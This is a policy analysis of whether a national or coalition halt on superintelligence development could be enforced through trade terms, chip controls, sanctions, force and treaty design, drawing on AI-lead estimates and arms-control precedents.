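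The rewards for defecting would come mostly from the United States. *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how the United States could negotiate tariffs with countries such as Japan and Canada one at a time, pressing each where it is weakest. Acting in unison is meant to prevent this, but it spreads the retaliation only if the United States punishes every member equally. The United States could instead exempt one member in return for leaving and let the others see the result.

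ControlAI and Conjecture have acknowledged that the first version of the agreement did not address this problem. As one remedy, they have suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold an existing coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. They also argue that members would need to believe deeply in the danger, because a country that thinks superintelligence would end its independence is hard to bribe. This is probably right, and it means the coalition can't rely on trade terms to attract its founders.

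Leicht thinks that middle powers' market leverage is fading too. He argues that foreign rules influence American companies best when few politicians are paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Trager and colleagues call the GDPR one of the clearest examples of a local standard spreading abroad, affecting privacy rules in at least 120 countries. AI now gets much more attention from politicians. Leicht expects companies to enlist the American government whenever a European rule becomes burdensome, and notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act. If companies resist safety paperwork this strongly, they would fight much harder against rules meant to end their main project.

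GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, dismissed middle powers as having no coherent basis for alignment. The US government would benefit if they believed this, but the seven countries the *Taipei Times* names as possible members of a bloc do want different things from both superpowers.

Instead of joining, middle powers could follow Forethought's advice to secure access to frontier AI and build factories, robots, batteries and chips, which become more valuable as AI improves. This is a better-informed form of the Vassal's Wager, and it makes staying out more attractive to the countries the coalition needs first. But a superpower with superintelligence may no longer have any reason to keep its side of the bargain. Forethought recognises this and wants middle powers to make sure that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them,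 but they would have to trust the developer to build it that way.

### The same terms with both superpowers inside

MIRI's plan uses many of the same trade terms but starts from a much stronger position. Its founders, the United States and China, have about 43 per cent of the world economy. In the example above, joining a coalition of that size would be worth 4.3 points, more than any group of other countries gains by staying out. The founders would also control most of the world's advanced AI, so they could offer access to it, which a coalition of the EU and India could not.

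MIRI proposes to let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work and give poorer members technical assistance. Members would also ban AI services developed in non-member countries. This ban would give companies that follow the rules less reason to lobby against joining.

An import ban would do little harm to members of MIRI's proposed coalition, because hardly any leading AI services would come from outside it, but the same ban would be painful for the middle powers. Benefits would also cost less to provide, since the founders already own the data centres. They would need to guarantee access for long enough that a smaller country could plan around it. A promise that Washington or Beijing could withdraw at any time would be worth little to a country deciding whether to give up its own AI industry.

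MIRI relies on fear of superintelligence, not trade, to bring in the coalition's founding members. It also thinks that some powerful states or companies would be so attracted by the promise of unlimited wealth and power that no penalty could deter them. A coalition would then have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

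## Can chip controls, sanctions and force compel holdouts?

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI gives members three ways to stop a holdout, each harsher than the last.

1. **Denial.** Members refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. They also need the technical body's permission to sell an outsider any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the main processor in almost every new phone and laptop.
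2. **Pressure.** If there is credible evidence that a state is working toward superintelligence, members turn to trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. **Protective Actions.** As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize its chips or disable its facilities by military force.

Denying a holdout new chips works slowly because it keeps the chips it already has. MIRI expects these to break down or become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at a few years. At first the holdout could also rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but members could cut off rentals later.

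Researchers can take their knowledge to a holdout even if chips can't reach it. Treaty members would therefore forbid their citizens to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere, and anyone who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Visa bans that covered researchers could undermine this by keeping a holdout's best engineers at home, where the forbidden project could hire them. MIRI also wants to offer asylum to whistleblowers and safer jobs to former AI developers, so it would make more sense to deny visas only to officials.

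### When could members use force?

The draft limits Protective Actions to preventing superintelligence. A member that acts has to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. It can act without a prior vote, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as either could block an inspection, so the review would restrain these two states the least, even though they are the most able to strike.

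Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, but a holdout has made no such promise and could respond as it would to any other attack.

ControlAI's proposals are less detailed about force, and Miotti's 2026 essay doesn't mention it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of the middle-powers agreement, makes the boldest legal claim by proposing to treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack.

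| Proposal | Economic consequences | Force |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | No AI chips for any non-party; sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans for those pursuing superintelligence | Cyber operations, seizure or strikes, as a last resort |
| **Leahy and Alfour** | Export controls over large data centres; sanctions, tariffs or embargoes over heavy automation or AI in military command | A right of self-defence, with no procedure for using it |
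| **Miotti, 2026** | Export controls and sanctions, alongside intelligence cooperation | None named |
| **Middle-powers agreement** | No AI trade with any non-member; penalties up to complete isolation for crossing red lines | A right of self-defence in extreme cases |

The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers an attack that has not yet begun, and a training run is not obviously an attack at all. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that governments have nonetheless often tolerated strikes on the weapons programmes of so-called rogue states, but that the ban on using force to obtain treaties has been very effective. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that a state signs because of an unlawful threat of force is void. Force might therefore stop a project, but it could not lawfully bring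 the holdout into the treaty.

### Who controls the chips?

Making an AI chip takes several specialised steps, and very few companies can do any of them at the highest level. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and a factory prints the design onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Another company supplies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

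| Step | Main companies | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced production | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States has influence over the other steps too, because factories abroad depend on American tools and software, and American law restricts what those factories may sell to certain buyers.

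Chip controls are better at stopping a holdout from building its own chip industry than at keeping every chip out of the country. A chip industry needs every step in the table, so one determined government can hold a holdout back for years. The Netherlands, for example, has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Finished chips are easier to get, since one smuggler or careless seller may be enough.

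### What have export controls done to China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the ones it could sell there before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. By November 2026 Washington was tightening the rules again.

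China remains far behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest site was about that size in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger now has about 7 per cent of the capacity of today's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

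Memory is the main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. This implies that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

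These figures show that the controls have helped keep China behind the United States, but a halt requires China to be unable to train forbidden models at all. Running at half its theoretical speed, Horinger could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and one per cent of the site could do so in a month. The whole site could reach Aguirre's much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. Passing either limit would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, but export controls alone clearly can't enforce these limits in China. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total.

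The controls also encourage China to replace what it can't buy. In December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training a new model is harder than running a finished one, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. It describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

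Shan and Patel (2026) are more impressed in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They examined the chips and software that October and call Huawei's system mature. They think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. They also say that DeepSeek still cannot buy the computing power it needs. The shortage gives Washington bargaining power now, but it also gives Beijing a strong reason to end it.

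### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of sanctions successes is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. They scored each case on how far the sanctioning country achieved its goal and how much the sanctions contributed, so a partial result could count as a success. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape checked an earlier edition and rejected most of the successes it listed. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, later studied UN sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or goods.

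| Study | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes since the First World War | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases from the earlier edition | About 4% |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium | 63 episodes of UN sanctions | About 10% at changing behaviour; just over 25% at constraining it |

Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes in the earlier edition. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that they had never claimed sanctions worked without other kinds of pressure. Her reply is a good one in the case of a halt, because a coalition that combined sanctions with a threat of force would care whether the holdout stopped, whichever of the two was responsible.

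Even the higher figure is discouraging, because it includes many cases where the demands were modest. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a small change of policy, but 31 per cent of the time when it was to weaken a country's military power. The second goal is closer to what a halt would require, and a halt would also need more than partial success.

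These rates may understate what sanctions can do, because researchers can easily miss governments that give in before anyone punishes them. A dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers both threatened and imposed sanctions, and the threats succeeded more often. Nicholas Miller (2014) similarly found that, since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that start anyway tend to have little to lose, which makes the sanctions that follow look useless.

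South Korea and Taiwan both took steps toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s and retreated under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for their defence. A threat to withhold chips, trade or protection could probably stop a superintelligence project in most countries today, and perhaps prevent it from starting. China and the United States don't depend on any other country to that extent.

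### North Korea and Iran

MIRI calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea is a poor example. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and by 2017 had banned most of the country's main exports. North Korea had tested five more weapons by then and has kept adding to its arsenal. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop it.

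Enforcing sanctions on North Korea also depended on its neighbours China and Russia. Both voted for the sanctions, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. A coalition against superintelligence could similarly lose one of its main enforcers for reasons unrelated to AI.

Iran is better evidence that sanctions can work. After the United States and the EU sharply cut its oil sales in 2012, Iran negotiated, and in 2015 it agreed to strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. China and Russia were part of the agreement, and its demands were specific. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

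A holdout deciding whether to give up its AI project would have to consider whether it would still receive its reward after the next American election. MIRI's plan could make the offer more credible by letting the holdout keep some ability to restart its project if members broke their promises, but that would also make it easier for the holdout to cheat.

Force delayed Iran's nuclear programme without resolving the dispute over it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions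 returned in September 2025. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) reports that their return prompted new Iranian threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Iran had also reached a new understanding with the IAEA that month.

Losing track of an AI programme could be as bad for a halt as failing to destroy the programme. A large data centre is easier to find than a few hundred kilograms of uranium, but copies of a trained model are much harder to find. A strike on the data centre would destroy the chips, but the model and the people who built it might survive.

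### What if China is the holdout?

MIRI's account of chip denial is strongest when China has already joined the coalition. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. This is probably right, but it can't explain why China would join.

If China stayed out, it could keep making its own chips and sell some to other holdouts. It could also retaliate. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmaking and many other industries need. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States made a concession few other countries could have won, suspending a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

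Yudkowsky and Soares give the best answer among the plans. They expect fear of superintelligence to bring China in, and would coerce only those who remain unconvinced. This removes the circularity, but it means coercion can't replace persuasion. If China isn't persuaded, the coalition also loses much of its power over everyone else.

Miotti's 2026 version suggests another answer, because the Western countries and friendly democracies that control the supply chain could start pressuring China without its help. China's shortage of computing power might make a deal attractive, as Kokotajlo suggests, but only if joining would end the shortage. Current American controls would remain in force even if China banned superintelligence, so they give it no reason to do so.

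MIRI's draft could change this, because it presumes that members may buy AI chips. But selling the machines that make the chips requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States could still keep ASML's best equipment from China. China would get more chips but still depend on its rival for them. It might accept that if it feared superintelligence enough, but if it mainly wanted independence, it would be better off continuing to build its own chip industry.

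The problem is even harder if the holdout is the United States, a possibility the middle-powers agreement allows for. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and the United States already has more AI chips than any other country and could use them to keep racing for years.

| Measure | Small state without a chip industry | China | United States |
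|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip denial** | Could prevent a large project, apart from smuggling | Slows it, less so as domestic production grows | Needs allies to cut off their protector |
| **Sanctions** | Strong if the state depends on members | Costly for members, and China can retaliate | Few countries could sustain them |
| **Force** | Possible, but the project may restart in secret | Risks nuclear war | Risks nuclear war |

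The first column assumes that the small state has no nuclear weapons and no superpower to protect it. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and superpowers protected many small states during the Cold War.

### Could threats cause the war they are meant to prevent?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that superpowers will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. If one country's project seemed about to give it total dominance, its rival would sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try to gain such dominance. The paper calls this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

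In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely China is to force the United States to yield if the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to end its power. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to set the Americans back by half a year, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would yield. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent.

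The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and Washington does not yield. Many of those cases might stop short of war, but the conflict could escalate. For every three attacks that made Washington back down, two would not, so on these estimates anyone who counts on the threat must also accept a substantial risk that it fails. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and even the successful cases may only bring a delay.

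Critics of MAIM worry most about misjudgement. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear threshold, because everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded. AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. The rival might also act too soon. Delaney notes that China seems to have no missile that could reach American data centres and that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear, so Washington might mistake a limited strike for the start of a nuclear war. Defenders reply that sabotage would probably begin on a small scale, which would let each side learn what the other won't tolerate and leave time to negotiate.

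MIRI presents its agreement as a way to avoid such a conflict. Both sides accept numerical limits, inspectors can check a suspicion before anyone acts on it, and a dispute procedure lets the accused respond. These are advantages over MAIM, but they mostly protect members. A holdout has accepted no limits and admits no inspectors, so members would have to judge its intentions from intelligence, which can be badly wrong, as it was in 2003 when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

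Threats can also make a holdout hurry. A government that expects its chips to wear out and its enemies to attack has reason to finish its project quickly or move it somewhere safer. Katzke and Futerman argue that fear of war would deter a race, but that depends on the government thinking it would be caught in time. A government that thinks it can finish first may decide to race.

MIRI recognises this danger and another within the coalition. Members that discovered a holdout's project would probably try to sabotage it. But if they had their own chips and doubted the sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

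## Would a national halt last long enough for others to join?

Bringing other states into a treaty by example, demonstration, trade terms or coercion takes time, and a country that halts alone loses its lead while it waits. Once a rival had caught up, the government would struggle to justify the halt to its voters and generals. Other states therefore have to join before they overtake the country that halted.

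### How long a lead lasts

In 2025 Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months. They thought the next developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years" if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. Both figures are estimates of the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, and they say it is unclear how much longer.

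Newer measurements put the American lead at about the same length. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as an American one from the previous December, a gap of six months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months and linked this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one.

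Some tests show hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but it did worse on tests CAISI added, some of them unpublished. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that a leading Chinese model was well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The harder tests are the better guide here because a halt is meant to stop the most advanced capabilities, and models that are equally good at everyday work can still differ in those.

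Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A country considering a halt needs to know how long its rivals would take to reach its present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both for July. By the first measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By the second, Chinese developers would need 6.6 to 12.5 months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even if the fastest of them kept up its pace. The second figure is longer because the American frontier had been moving faster than the Chinese one. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would match Claude Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's capability index by March 2027, about nine months after Anthropic released Fable 5.

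### A faster race

The pace of progress also affects how much advantage a lead gives. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this length was doubling about every 131 days, or 4.3 months. By November, it was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On that trend, the AI of a rival seven months behind could handle tasks of about seven hours.

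METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to the summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

AI-accelerated research could lengthen or shorten a halting country's lead. If seven months now bring twice as much progress as before, a rival still working at the old pace would need 14 months to cover the same ground. But a rival whose models became good enough to automate research would also speed up, while the halting country had banned the practice. Outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)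 notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so even Congress might not know how large the country's lead was when it voted on a halt.

A halt would also slow China directly. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to stop. If American companies released nothing new, Chinese companies would soon run out of better models to learn from, much as Kokotajlo expects.

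Chinese companies would not stop during an American halt. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so the failure of one or two would hardly extend an American lead. One of these companies, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

### How long states take to join

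Arms-control treaties have mostly moved much more slowly than this.

| Treaty | Opened | Ratifications needed | Took effect | When the main powers joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty** | August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | October 1963 | Those three immediately; France and China never |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | July 1968 | The same three and 40 others | March 1970 | The United States and Soviet Union in 1970; France and China in 1992 |
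| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | January 1993 | Any 65 states | April 1997 | The United States and China in April 1997; Russia that November |
| **Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty** | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | Britain and France in 1998; Russia in 2000, withdrawn in 2023; the United States and China have only signed |

France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it let them keep their nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, which could have built nuclear weapons and had to promise not to, ratified in 1975 and 1976. The dates in the table also leave out the time spent negotiating, which was more than a decade for chemical weapons.

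The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the encouraging case. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Negotiators in Moscow agreed a text in under two weeks that July, and the treaty took effect four months after his speech. But the American, British and Soviet governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn. They also gave up less than it seemed, because the treaty allowed underground tests, which the superpowers continued for decades.

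Similarly, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. It needed the consent of only three states and required members to do little more than warn their neighbours.

A single state under threat can move even faster. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention less than four weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when American air strikes were apparently imminent. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. The quick cases therefore involve a recent scare or a threat, and either modest demands or a member that cheated. States would have to join a halt as quickly as they joined these treaties, though it would demand far more of them.

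### An example with both clocks

Suppose the United States halts on 1 January 2027 and opens a treaty for signature the same day. Suppose also that its best models are eight points ahead of China's on Epoch AI's capability index. That was the average gap Epoch AI found in 2026 between the best closed models and the best openly released ones, which are mostly Chinese. If Chinese developers then improve by 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI says the frontier has advanced since September 2024, they catch up in about seven months.

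If the treaty takes as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, 51 months, it would take effect in April 2031. By then, Chinese developers would have been ahead for more than three and a half years. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | China catches up after | Treaty takes effect after |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 months | 51 months |
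| China improves at half the speed, with no new American models to copy | 14 months | 51 months |
| China improves by 25 points a year, the trend scaling01 found for Anthropic | 4 months | 51 months |
| The treaty moves as fast as the 1963 test ban did after Kennedy's speech | 7 months | 4 months |

The treaty takes effect before China catches up only in the last row. For the slower treaty to take effect in time, the United States would need a lead of about 60 points instead of eight, or Chinese progress would have to fall below two points a year. No measured lead is close to 60 points, and slowing China that much would require something like a successful blockade of chips, talent and ideas.

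The result could also change if superintelligence were a long way off. Being overtaken is a political problem for the halting country, but the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent comes only when somebody builds superintelligence. If Chinese developers needed another four years after catching up, the treaty would still come in time, provided American voters tolerated being behind until then. Mowshowitz's reading of the METR assessment makes four years look optimistic, because he says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

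A joint halt by the United States and China would allow more time. If the next developer is a couple of years behind, the two countries would have about that long to bring the few states that could catch up into the treaty or block their progress. They could not count on ordinary accession to work that quickly, since fewer than 30 states had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention two years after it opened for signature.

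### Countries that stopped testing alone

Governments have several times halted nuclear tests without waiting for a treaty, and these halts give some idea of how long a country will wait for others to join. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, just after finishing a large series. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after six months. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests again in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States never joined, and he ended it after about 19 months.

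Gorbachev's second attempt at halting Soviet nuclear tests, in October 1991, went much better. France suspended its tests the following April and the US Congress stopped American ones that autumn. Britain, which used the American test site in Nevada, had to stop too. France returned to testing for a few months in 1995 and 1996, and China continued until July 1996, so it took almost five years for all five recognised nuclear powers to stop.

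The countries that stopped nuclear testing first could wait for others to join. The Cold War had ended, and after hundreds of tests neither Washington nor Moscow had to fear that a few more Chinese tests would leave it defenceless. Waiting would be much harder for a country that halted AI development, because seven months might be enough to lose its lead.

### Duties that wait for enough members

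The middle-powers agreement, like Leahy and Alfour's proposed limits on chips, would protect early signers by binding nobody until enough states have joined. In the example, the United States would sign in 2027 but keep developing AI until China had ratified, so it would not lose its lead while it waited. But China would not stop either, so the threshold would give the world no more time, and both countries might reach superintelligence before the treaty took effect.

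The test-ban treaty of 1996 shows how individual states can hold up a treaty that needs all of them to ratify. Its negotiators wanted every state with nuclear potential to join from the start, so they listed 44 states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, and decided that the treaty would take effect only once all 44 had ratified. India objected to the rule and refused to sign. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Indonesia did not ratify until 2012, and Egypt has linked its decision to Israel's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2025 nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing, although more than 170 states had ratified.

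A long list of required ratifiers is risky even if every state on it is fairly willing. If each of 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would ratify in that time would be only about 10 per cent. With two states it would be 90 per cent.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it is not in force. States have set up most of its monitoring network, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, and a halt to superintelligence development would depend on inspections.

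The Chemical Weapons Convention had a lower threshold for taking effect. Any 65 states could bring it into force by ratifying, so no single government could hold it up. Under that rule the 1996 nuclear test ban would have taken effect in the early 2000s, but it would have bound Britain, France and Russia and not the United States or China. The chemical treaty avoided this problem mainly because Washington and Moscow had already decided to destroy their stockpiles. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty took effect without binding any nuclear-armed state.

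| Rule for a halt treaty | Closest precedent | Protection for early signers | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | Chemical Weapons Convention | Weak, since every serious rival may be outside | No single state |
| The United States and China | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Good, until a third country catches up | Either of the two |
| Every state with a sizeable AI industry | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Best | Any state on the list |

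The middle row, which requires only a short list of states to join, looks like the best choice for a halt. It gives the United States and China a veto, but either could defeat the halt anyway by staying out. A short list prevents a minor power from holding up the treaty over an unrelated quarrel. It does nothing about a major power that doesn't want to join. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, would still not be in force even if only the five recognised nuclear powers had needed to ratify it.

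The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set very demanding conditions for taking effect but let any state waive them for itself. Mexico and others waived them and were bound within two years. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them until 1994. A halt treaty could similarly let Canada accept its duties immediately while the United States and China waited for each other. This would suit countries with little to lose, but it would not slow the two leading countries.

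### Companies and researchers that leave

A halt can also weaken because the people it stops may continue their work elsewhere. MIRI worries that if even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, projects there would benefit disproportionately. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. MIRI adds that a member government could secretly send its own research abroad, which would make its partners suspicious of every laboratory in a non-member state.

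MIRI relies mainly on a ban on assisting forbidden research anywhere, backed by interviews, auditors in selected organisations and warnings against travel to rogue states. The ban would be much weaker if one country acted alone, because most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. An American who moved to Singapore to train models would be fairly safe from extradition until Singapore passed a similar law.

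The United States can still restrict the work its own people do abroad. In October 2022 it barred citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and American engineers began leaving Chinese chip companies within days. Such a rule would not cover the many foreign researchers at American AI companies, who could go home. Some of the best are Chinese, and they would have plenty of employers to choose from among Gul's dozens of companies.

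### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would shorten the halting country's lead and undermine any limit it had set. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about a hundredfold over the 51 months that the chemical treaty took. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

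The plans would restrict AI research itself. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban. MIRI's proposed agreement would also let its technical body tighten the agreement's thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would last for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected.

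A treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't joined it. MIRI expects that a rogue state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage in computing power. That may be true of a small state, but China has far more chips and researchers than the outsider MIRI has in mind, so the United States could not rely on this estimate if it halted alone.

### Repeal

A later government could end the halt. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office, even though the reporting rule had not prevented any training. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, but companies losing business to foreign competitors would lobby against it from the start, and every Chinese release that beat the frozen American models would help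 their case.

MIRI's agreement makes leaving difficult. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could produce superintelligence, and members may still act against it afterwards if it races to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, requires three months' notice and no disarmament. A superpower that had decided to leave seems unlikely to carry out MIRI's terms, and a country halting alone would have no partners to insist on them.

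Destroying AI chips in advance would be a more reliable way to make a halt last. Scher and colleagues note that if states decommissioned their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. A country halting alone has another reason to keep its chips, because it may need them if no other country follows. But rivals can see that it could restart, which makes its halt less reassuring.

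Congress could instead pass a halt that lapsed after a year unless China had joined. Opponents at home would know that the US would not halt alone for more than a year, and supporters would have a deadline for negotiations with China. But a Chinese government that wanted to win the race to superintelligence could keep developing and wait for the halt to lapse.
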